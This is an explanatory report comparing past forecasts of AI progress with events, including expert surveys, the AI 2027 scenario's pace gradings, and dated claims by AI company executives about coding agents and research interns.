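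The 50% date hardly moved for six years, and in the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, it was 2060. In October 2023, Korzekwa and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, and the date moved to 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the resulting paper, also reported a 10% chance by 2027. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Forecasts can reasonably change with news, but a 13-year change in one year suggests that the researchers had expected much less progress that year.

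On a similar question, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116, compared with 2164 in the survey a year earlier. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the two questions' dates is hard to justify and suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording. The shift between surveys is therefore more informative than any particular date.

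In 2023 the researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could fine-tune a language model, meaning train it further for a particular purpose. AI probably reached that milestone early. One of RE-Bench's seven tasks is to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model, and by the end of 2025 an agent had beaten the human baseline on average across five of the seven tasks.

### What the errors have in common

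Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, reviewed its forecasts for the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that they were somewhat too high on almost every test and much too low on revenue, with a forecast of $17 billion against an actual $30.5 billion. This is the reverse of a common view that people underrate how fast AI's test scores will rise and overrate how useful it will be.

The first half of the common view was true of most forecasters in 2021 and 2022. It is still true of the expert panel, judging by its programming forecasts. But it was not true of the AI Digest participants, whose test forecasts were about right overall, or of the AI 2027 scenario on SWE-bench Verified. People who follow AI closely seem to have corrected the old error, and some have overcorrected.

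People can underestimate how quickly customers will buy AI and still overestimate how quickly it will change employment or politics. Forecasters who were unusually optimistic about AI still underestimated revenue by almost half. In last year's edition of McKinsey's survey of companies, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year, but *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that only about half that share have since seen a reduction. The AI Digest participants also expected far more public concern about AI than there was.

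Cotra's forecasts for 2026 help to distinguish how well AI does on tests from how well it does practical tasks. In January Cotra named five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. The tasks covered games, planning events, video, game design and mathematics. In August Cotra scored the forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models. AI was well ahead of the forecast in mathematics. Several systems had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, though people disagreed about whether it could write them up as a publishable paper. No one had shown an agent organising a children's birthday party from start to finish, and none was close to organising a wedding.

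Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than forecast, but the probabilities may still prove well calibrated. By August AI had clearly done two of the five easier tasks, probably could do a third, and was on track for a fourth. Of the five harder tasks, it had arguably done only the mathematics one. If AI ends up completing four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, the results will match Cotra's probabilities exactly. Cotra points out that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI, so AI may be making less progress on vaguer work than its success on this list suggests.

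Many of the larger errors followed sudden jumps in performance, such as Minerva's on MATH, o3's on FrontierMath and the Mythos preview's on time horizons. Before a jump, the recent trend makes fast progress look unlikely, and afterwards forecasters may be tempted to expect another jump. For example, the median forecast made before o3 for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was below the 24% that o3 scored in December 2024.

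## How has the AI 2027 scenario compared with events?

Unlike tournament forecasts, which answer separate questions, *AI 2027* tells a single story in which each advance leads to the next. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and that they had tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. Readers can check the story's dates and numbers against events.

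### What the scenario predicted

*Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by scenario co-author Scott Alexander, summarises the scenario. Agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes human level around the middle of the year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

The scenario's predictions for the first two years are more detailed. It predicted that by mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, but few people would use them. Coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat and sometimes save days of work. Late in 2025 a fictional company, OpenBrain, would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals and have a model especially good at helping with AI research. In 2026 AI would automate much of coding, and the Chinese government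 would bring the country's AI projects together. By the end of that year the leading company would have annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast.

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Events that move somewhat more slowly than the scenario are therefore compatible with their views.

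The AI 2027 scenario has no probabilities attached, so it can't have a Brier score. Counting its errors wouldn't help much, because a long, detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Its authors instead compare the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario.

### The pace multiplier

The pace multiplier is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the forecast predicted. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as predicted.

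In the scenario, for example, the leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, about six months after publication. That is about 0.4 times the scenario's pace (2.5 divided by 6), close to the authors' own figure of 0.44.

A pace can then be converted into a new date for any later event in the story:

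New date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

The AI Futures Project applies this to the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The scenario reaches this point at the beginning of 2027, 1.75 years after its start in April 2025 (2025.25). At a pace of 0.75, the same progress takes 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.33 years, which moves the date to 2025.25 + 2.33 = 2027.58, around the start of August 2027.

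The table applies the same formula to paces that appear in the project's gradings.

| Pace | Where it comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Time horizon, against the model's central trajectory | December 2026 |
| 0.90 | Top of the range in August 2026 | March 2027 |
| 0.75 | The project's working figure in August 2026 | August 2027 |
| 0.65 | Overall figure in February 2026 | December 2027 |
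| 0.44 | Valuation in February 2026 | March 2029 |
| 0.17 | Uplift in February 2026 | mid-2035 |

The formula assumes that the pace stays constant, which is doubtful. In February the authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. At a constant pace of 0.65, the scenario's climb from automated coding to superintelligence, originally set in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Adjusted for the expected slowdown, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

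### How the authors graded it

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. Much as the scenario predicted, OpenAI had launched an agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people used the agent. The main misjudgement was the size of the leading company's advantage, which the project now estimates at no more than two months.

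The measures differed widely.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened | Verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Surprisingly slow |
| 80% time horizon | Two versions of the trajectory | Longer horizons at a steady pace | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 | 0.44 |
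| Computing power | Rapid growth | Probably no training run much larger than one completed by February 2025 | Mostly on pace, very uncertain |
| Uplift in AI software research | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | Late-2025 level about what the authors had assumed for early 2025 | 0.17 |

Comparing time horizons with the AI 2027 forecast gives two results because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The April 2025 model behind the forecast produced many possible trajectories, some of which reached superhuman coding in March 2027, as the story does. METR's 80% time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central one of these, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the published graph. That line rose more than one and a half times as fast as the trajectory it should have shown, and using it makes the converted date for the Automated Coder almost a year later.

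Even the better verdict was fragile, because the forecast trajectory gets steeper over time. The central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, released in April, had a horizon of about four hours, somewhat more than the three that the Forecasting Research Institute quoted. Getting from four hours to 120 by December would take about five doublings, or one about every eight weeks. Other figures in the critique imply that the best models had reached roughly six to nine hours by autumn, so the time horizon has probably fallen well behind a trajectory it matched in February. The critique also compares the original AI 2027 forecast with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the forecast overstates the length of task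 AI can do there by more than 100 times. AI 2027 had predicted some gap between test tasks and real ones.

The uplift figure is misleading in the other direction. The AI Futures Project explained that the authors wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools, and that they had assumed too high an uplift at the start. Uplift grew during 2025, but most of that growth only brought it up to the assumed starting point.

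The blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, so 17% was the figure to focus on. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the slope of the line was about as expected but its level was lower. Eli Lifland, another author, wrote that the pace was "17% slower", but that would be a multiplier of 0.83, which doesn't fit the project's statements that uplift was far behind its other measures. Kokotajlo's explanation is more convincing. An error in the starting level can make the pace look very slow even if growth is as expected, so it would be a mistake to convert 0.17 into a date of 2035. The lower level still matters, because AI that speeds up research less than expected takes longer to trigger the scenario's intelligence explosion.

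### How averaging changes the answer

The February figure of 65% is an average of category averages. Grouping the 15 numerical predictions this way gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Without the grouping, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. The grouping was meant to keep one subject from dominating, since seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. This is a reasonable choice, but it affects the forecast for the Automated Coder, which arrives around April 2028 at 58% and around May 2027 at 84%.

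In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90%. The increase partly reflected events. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and Lifland, commenting on Second Thoughts, put the leading companies' valuations close to the $1 trillion predicted for April 2026. But the project had also changed what it counted. It dropped the mid-2025 test predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, and it began grading public and internal uplift separately. The higher estimate therefore does not reliably show how much progress sped up.

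In August, the scenario's worst result was for public attention to AI, which the authors had tied to a survey that showed no increase. They thought the survey might be a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the post that announced the new estimate, trusted the survey more, arguing that the authors mostly hear from people who already care about AI. An author agreed that personal impressions are biased but raised a different objection, that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI advances. Removing public attention from the average would have made the forecast dates earlier.

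The authors also admitted that some of their predictions for 2026 were wrong. They saw no sign that China had consolidated its AI projects, and they did not think Anthropic and OpenAI had become secure against organised criminals and disloyal staff, as the scenario's leading company had. But they judged the early-2026 chapter on coding automation "very on-point".

### A model that reached infinity

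The pace multiplier is one of several ways the AI Futures Project forecasts dates. For the scenario, the project also built a statistical model, described in its *Timelines Forecast*, that extended METR's time-horizon trend to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer.

One curve in the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take only ten times as long as the first, so if the first takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. A pseudonymous critic objected in 2025 that the starting horizon hardly matters on this curve, because even an agent limited to tasks of a few seconds would become superhuman at nearly the same time. The critic also complained that the authors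 had not explained the model clearly. One author accepted some of the criticisms and promised several changes to the write-up, but still disagreed about method.

The assumption also affected the project's next model, which had 33 parameters. In February METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) noted that changing just one of them, which controls whether successive doublings get easier, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative had eight parameters. The criticism is strong because the parameter concerns horizons much longer than any METR has measured, so the data barely constrain it.

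### How the authors' dates moved

The authors have published several revisions, and the table follows Kokotajlo and Lifland, who have the longest record.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Most likely year 2027, median somewhat later | 2030 for the superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Little changed | Little changed |
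| November 2026 | 2027 for a more advanced milestone | 2027 for a more advanced milestone |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published on December 31, 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had, in large part because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Lifland's own date moved later by only about two years, because Lifland had distrusted the original model and chosen 2030 when it gave December 2028.

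Three months later the dates moved most of the way back. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited a faster trend on METR's revised tasks, which new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued. It also cited Claude Code's annualised revenue, which had reached more than $2.5 billion within nine months of release. Kokotajlo cut his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

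Lowering the required horizon was a judgement about how capable agents need to be, separate from any measurement of how fast they are improving. If horizons double every four months, cutting the requirement to a third brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

### Extrapolating uplift

By August 2026 the authors agreed that the time horizon had serious weaknesses as a basis for forecasting dates. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The authors instead gave the most weight to a method based on coding uplift, which is how much AI increases the productivity of software engineers at AI companies, and also used one based on companies' revenue.

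The uplift method extrapolates the uplift minus 1, which is the part of the speed that comes from AI. An engineer who works at the old speed has an uplift of 1 and an excess of 0. The calculation needs three inputs:

- uplift today, which Kokotajlo put at 2;
- the time in which the excess doubles, which Kokotajlo put at 5 months;
- the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo put at 20.

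The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
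| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

With this method, uncertainty about the required uplift matters much less, since raising the requirement from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by only about four months. However, the result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody measures well. The estimate of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey, and the estimate of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, comes from METR's study of programmers.

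The evidence for the doubling time is also rough. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 for one model and 4 for another seven months later, which implies that the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second model was unusually far above the trend, and then to 5 in deference to colleagues. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable because the first figure is a median among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. Exaggeration by respondents would matter less if it were constant, because it would affect the level of uplift more than its growth.

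A reader made the more basic objection that AI that makes engineers 20 times as fast may still depend on them, so firing them would stop the work. The project's full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, but the uplift data can't test that assumption.

Kokotajlo was encouraged that the three methods gave almost the same date. The authors acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased their choice of parameters, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting its inputs. They also stated for the first time that all their dates assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible. This makes the dates harder to score, because a miss could be attributed to any deliberate slowdown by governments or companies.

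### The November update

The agreement between methods did not last. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because METR reported that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI explains 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup from AI that large by November.

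The new forecast concerns the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. In November, all the authors thought it likely to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

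The authors calculated that an acceleration of 1.7 was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. It took 19 months instead of 24, a pace of about 1.26 times the scenario's. In February the AI-driven speedup of research had been their slowest measure, at 0.17. So large a change in nine months reflects how poorly anyone can measure the speedup as much as how fast it grew. At the low end of METR's range, an overall speedup of 1.3, AI's share would be only about 1.24. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but adds that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

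The update included several extrapolations, with medians from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most rely on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, so their rough agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent methods would be.

Other forecasters found the change too large. Zvi Mowshowitz, on the thezvi blog, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and thought that many people were only now reacting to evidence that had been available for months. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research but not about the next step, from superhuman researchers to AI that beats experts in every field. That step may depend on data from outside AI research that takes time to collect. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments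 had probably caused some of Anthropic's acceleration.

### Grading one's own forecast

The people who wrote AI 2027 also chose which predictions to grade, how to measure them and how to average the results. Each choice can move the date by months. They published a spreadsheet of their estimates and reported the averages they rejected. Several of their choices counted against them. For example, they included public attention, which lowered the score, and they graded uplift against their original assumption instead of correcting the baseline.

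*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. Taking six months to do what the scenario expected in five is a pace of roughly 83%, well above the 65% that the scenario's authors reported a few months later. But the check covered the predictions that were easiest to verify.

The disputed part of the scenario covers a period that has not yet arrived, which is a bigger problem than self-grading. Many people who doubted that AI would transform the world in 2027 also expected agents to improve in 2025 and 2026. The blog Second Thoughts argued that both sides would predict similar events until AI is very powerful, so a good score for the first two years does little to settle the dispute. Lifland replied that evidence would emerge earlier, though people would need care to interpret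 it, and the blog softened its wording. Measuring how much AI speeds up research could provide such evidence, because the scenario depends on that speed-up and the sceptical view does not.

### Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is another widely read forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades its predictions in words and gives no pace multiplier. It rates three as on track: growth in AI's abilities, growth in the computing power behind them, and companies' spending. It rates one as wrong and two as still open, including AGI by 2027.

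The scorecard's author tried to grade each claim as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it, but an "on track" grade can rest on indirect evidence. Aschenbrenner predicted that models would outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. The evidence for grading this prediction "on track" is mainly test scores, such as about 83% on a benchmark of professional tasks, along with companies' use of agents in their products. A strict reader could ask for proof of success in real work.

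The prediction about computing power is easier to check. Aschenbrenner expected the effective computing power behind AI to grow about tenfold a year, with more hardware and better algorithms each contributing about a threefold increase. A separate audit by Delisle, which the scorecard cites, found this "roughly supported", though individual models were up to about three times higher or lower than the trend implied. That gap equals about six months of growth, so the timing of any one model remained hard to predict.

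The clear miss in AI 2027 was its forecast that freely available models would fade. In 2026 DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of such models, were only about three to six months behind the best models. AI 2027 also predicted that China's best models would be about six months behind, and its authors counted a similar gap as a success.

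## Have AI companies met the dates they set for their agents?

Executives at AI companies have also named dates by which their agents would be able to do certain things. They see new models before the public does and can direct staff and money towards a target, but they also have products to sell. Several of their best-known dates have passed, though few of the statements included a way to judge whether the date was met, so the answer often depends on how one interprets the wording.

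### Altman on agents joining the workforce

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year, with a real effect on how much companies produce. The most natural test of this forecast is whether, by the end of 2025, ordinary companies were giving agents work that employees would otherwise have done and were producing noticeably more as a result. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was more specific and expected ChatGPT to start doing real-world tasks such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

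A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this had happened. Agents had become very good at programming jobs with many steps, but no one had built an equivalent for other kinds of work. Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website.

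Altman's forecast can also be read more loosely, as applying to programming alone. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, reports that the amount of code each of the company's engineers merged (added to the shared codebase) was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. So agents did change output at one company, but even at OpenAI they were not yet a routine part of the work. According to OpenAI, the median researcher there used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and the agents' total working time stayed below that of the human staff until June. The independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) called 2026 the year agentic engineering "really took off" at OpenAI, as at almost every other company. For programming, Altman's date was perhaps six months to a year too early.

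On a very strict reading, "we may see" rules nothing out, so the statement was never a forecast. Altman was slightly more definite about artificial general intelligence, saying in an interview quoted by VentureBeat that it would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029.

### Amodei on 90% of code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He expected programmers to go on deciding what to build and whether a design was secure (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

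The latest date in Amodei's forecast was 10 September 2025, but he did not specify whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all the code produced, and on that reading his forecast was far off. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put AI's share of the code in its repositories at 20% to 30%, and Sundar Pichai put Google's share at more than 30%, so both companies would have had to roughly triple their share within five months.

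A fairer test is the code merged at Anthropic, since Amodei was describing what his own company was finding and later cited that code to defend the forecast. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reads the forecast this way and calls the reading charitable. The table shows how the figures for Anthropic changed.

| Date | Who gave the figure | AI's share of Anthropic's code |
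|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits, as a percentage of merged code |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90%, then only "on many teams" |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | About 50% of merged code |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code | "Pretty much 100%" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% of merged code |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's stock-market filing | More than 90% of code contributions |

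Redwood Research concluded in October 2025 that the prediction had probably failed. Some teams at Anthropic had reached 90%, but most had not. The company-wide share was closer to 90% if one counted all useful code, including single-use scripts, but few people would have understood Amodei that way.

If the share of merged code passed 90% between May and September 2026, that was 14 to 18 months after the forecast. Even against the six-month end of Amodei's range, this is a pace multiplier of 0.33 to 0.43. Redwood Research, which criticized the forecast, had guessed 9 to 15 months, which was probably a little early as well. Redwood also calculated that a forecast of "three to six months" implies about a 65% chance within six months. If the event doesn't happen in that time, the forecast's Brier score is 0.42.

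The September 2026 figure comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes, or state how much of the code went into use without human edits. The May and September figures may therefore count slightly different things. Anthropic also warned investors that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics.

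The second half of Amodei's forecast, that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026, also did not come true for merged code, because AI's share was only somewhat above 80% two months later. It did come true if one accepts Cherny's "pretty much 100%", which Fortune (2026) reported in January. The company's own figure four months after that remark was lower, which is a reason to prefer written, measured figures to what executives say in passing.

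Much less is known about other firms. Amodei claimed in October 2025 that the prediction was true at "a number of companies that we work with", but he did not name them. Anthropic is a poor guide to the rest of the industry because its staff use AI so heavily. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the value of that use, at the prices customers pay, first exceeded the company's monthly wage bill, excluding shares, in April 2026. A customer that used AI as intensively would spend more on it than on staff.

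Amodei also complained that people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic "didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He was right that layoffs were the wrong test. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while AI came to write most of its code.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman said in a livestream that it was "plausible that by September of next year" OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the remark and a second goal, "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman also wrote on X that "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

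On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The natural test is roughly whether a researcher could give the system an intern's work and supervise it about as much as they would an intern.

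OpenAI's evidence was mostly about how much its staff used agents. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a human researcher. One team had stopped holding technical help sessions for colleagues because agents now handled those problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers agents could replace. An agent that works all night on a failed idea raises the figure as much as one that succeeds.

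The evidence on success was more relevant and more mixed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Later that month Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at the company, said its models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no help (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). By November, agents were still failing three quarters of the hardest coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

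These interventions do not refute the claim, because human interns need supervision too. Before the deadline, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. OpenAI's figures do not satisfy a strict reading of the claim, in which the system must reliably finish several days of work with only occasional guidance. The system plainly meets OpenAI's own definition, which says it "can" carry out such tasks and so requires it to manage only some of them.

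Independent commentators reported OpenAI's verdict without fully accepting it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, attributed the claim of success to the company's "own metrics". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) thought the metrics were probably accurate, but objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition and graded the result, and that nobody outside the company could check. It suggested testing whether better models arrive faster than before, which would show whether agents speed up research but not whether they deserve to be called interns.

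### Anthropic on powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House, which was preparing an AI strategy, that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations the same month that such models would be "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across a whole bunch of fields" and could do any job a person can do remotely on a computer, including tasks that take weeks or months.

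Amodei's own forecast was later than his company's, beginning at about the time Anthropic's window ends. He thought this would take another two to four years, until between March 2027 and March 2029, and put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". Redwood Research, which mentions only the company's date, worried in 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit a mistake if it missed that date.

With a few months left, the forecast could still come true if read loosely. In mathematics, AI has done work that would make any person famous, such as the Navier–Stokes solution, and Patwardhan credits OpenAI's models with helping to solve more than 100 problems that had been open for decades. But the forecast was for "a whole bunch" of fields, and mathematics is only one. Anthropic also wrote in June that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and a colleague who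 can do any remote job needs that judgement.

In November, the AI Futures Project estimated a 35% to 65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If the chance were the same in every month, that would roughly imply a 14% to 30% chance of meeting the natural reading by the end of March 2027. The true chance may be lower, because those forecasters expect faster progress than most and probably think the later months are likelier than the earlier ones. Anthropic will probably miss its date, but if the date is only a year or so too early, it will still have been closer than the predictions in most expert surveys.

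### Musk on human-level AI

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has given several dates for when AI will be smarter than people. In a 2020 interview with The New York Times, he predicted that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024, he told Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would come "probably next year, within two years". In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum, he said he expected it by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest.

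Musk forecast AI smarter than the smartest human, which most naturally means a system that can beat the best people at any intellectual task. No system could do this by July 2025 or April 2026, the first two deadlines. Even in August 2026, Cotra knew of no agent that had organised a children's birthday party from start to finish. A looser standard, winning at some demanding task, would make the forecast empty, because chess computers met it in the 1990s. The third deadline has not yet passed. Musk has moved the deadline and kept much the same confidence, as he did with self-driving cars.

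### The verdicts

| Statement | Due | Natural reading | Looser reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed | Met in programming | Missed |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | 8 to 12 months late at Anthropic | Met on some teams | Missed across the industry |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed | Met, if Cherny was right | Missed |
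| OpenAI: a research intern | September 2026 | Met, on OpenAI's evidence | Met | Not shown |
| Musk: AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | Missed | Met at some tasks | Missed |
| Musk: AI smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | Missed | Met at some tasks | Missed |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Open, unlikely | Arguably met in mathematics | Open, very unlikely |

Six of the seven claims have come due. On the natural reading, one came true on time, one came true late and four failed. On the loose reading all six came true, and on the strict reading none clearly did. The results depend more on the choice of reading than on what the agents did, and a speaker who chooses afterwards can always find a reading that makes the claim true. The on-time rate of one in six is not a base rate for company forecasts in general, because these are the most famous claims and were chosen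 partly for being bold.

A missed forecast was late rather than wrong if what it predicted happened afterward. Amodei's forecast about code was late. AI's share of the code at Anthropic went from almost nothing to over 90% in about a year and a half, which few outsiders would have believed in March 2025. Altman's forecast was late for programmers, and it is too soon to know for most other workers. Musk's two expired forecasts can't be called late until a machine meets the standard. The distinction matters less to anyone who acted on the date. A company that stopped hiring programmers in March 2025 because it expected AI to write 90% of its code by September would have been short of staff whether the forecast was late or wrong.

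Altman's hedges, "plausible" and "may totally fail," would have excused a miss in September 2026. After OpenAI declared success, he told developers that the company had predicted the result a year earlier, according to Constantin. A hedged claim can never be wrong if it counts as a prediction when it succeeds and as a mere possibility when it fails. Of these statements, only Amodei's two-to-four-year forecast came with a probability, and it can't be scored until 2029.

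Most incentives favour early dates. Fast progress attracts investors and customers, and Infobae cites a trade publication's remark that the 90% figure doubles as advertising for Claude Code, which writes the code. Redwood Research notes that Amodei also had an interest in appearing to have been right. But companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, which may be why Anthropic's written figures were lower than what its staff claimed in conversation. Claims of rapid automation also alarm the public and governments. OpenAI stressed in its announcement that people still set its research priorities, and on the same day its chief scientist published an essay hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Redwood Research feared that grading forecasts harshly might teach executives to stop making checkable ones, and it promised to praise those who continued.

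Inside knowledge seems to have helped in predicting the direction of change more than its timing. Amodei knew how quickly Anthropic's engineers were adopting its tools and still expected 90% about a year too soon. In October 2025 he also overstated the current share, while Redwood Research came closer using published remarks and conversations with employees. OpenAI's goal did better, but it was for the company's own system, and OpenAI could define the goal, work towards it and declare it met. Altman had no such control over how quickly other companies would reorganise their work around agents, and his forecast about them failed.

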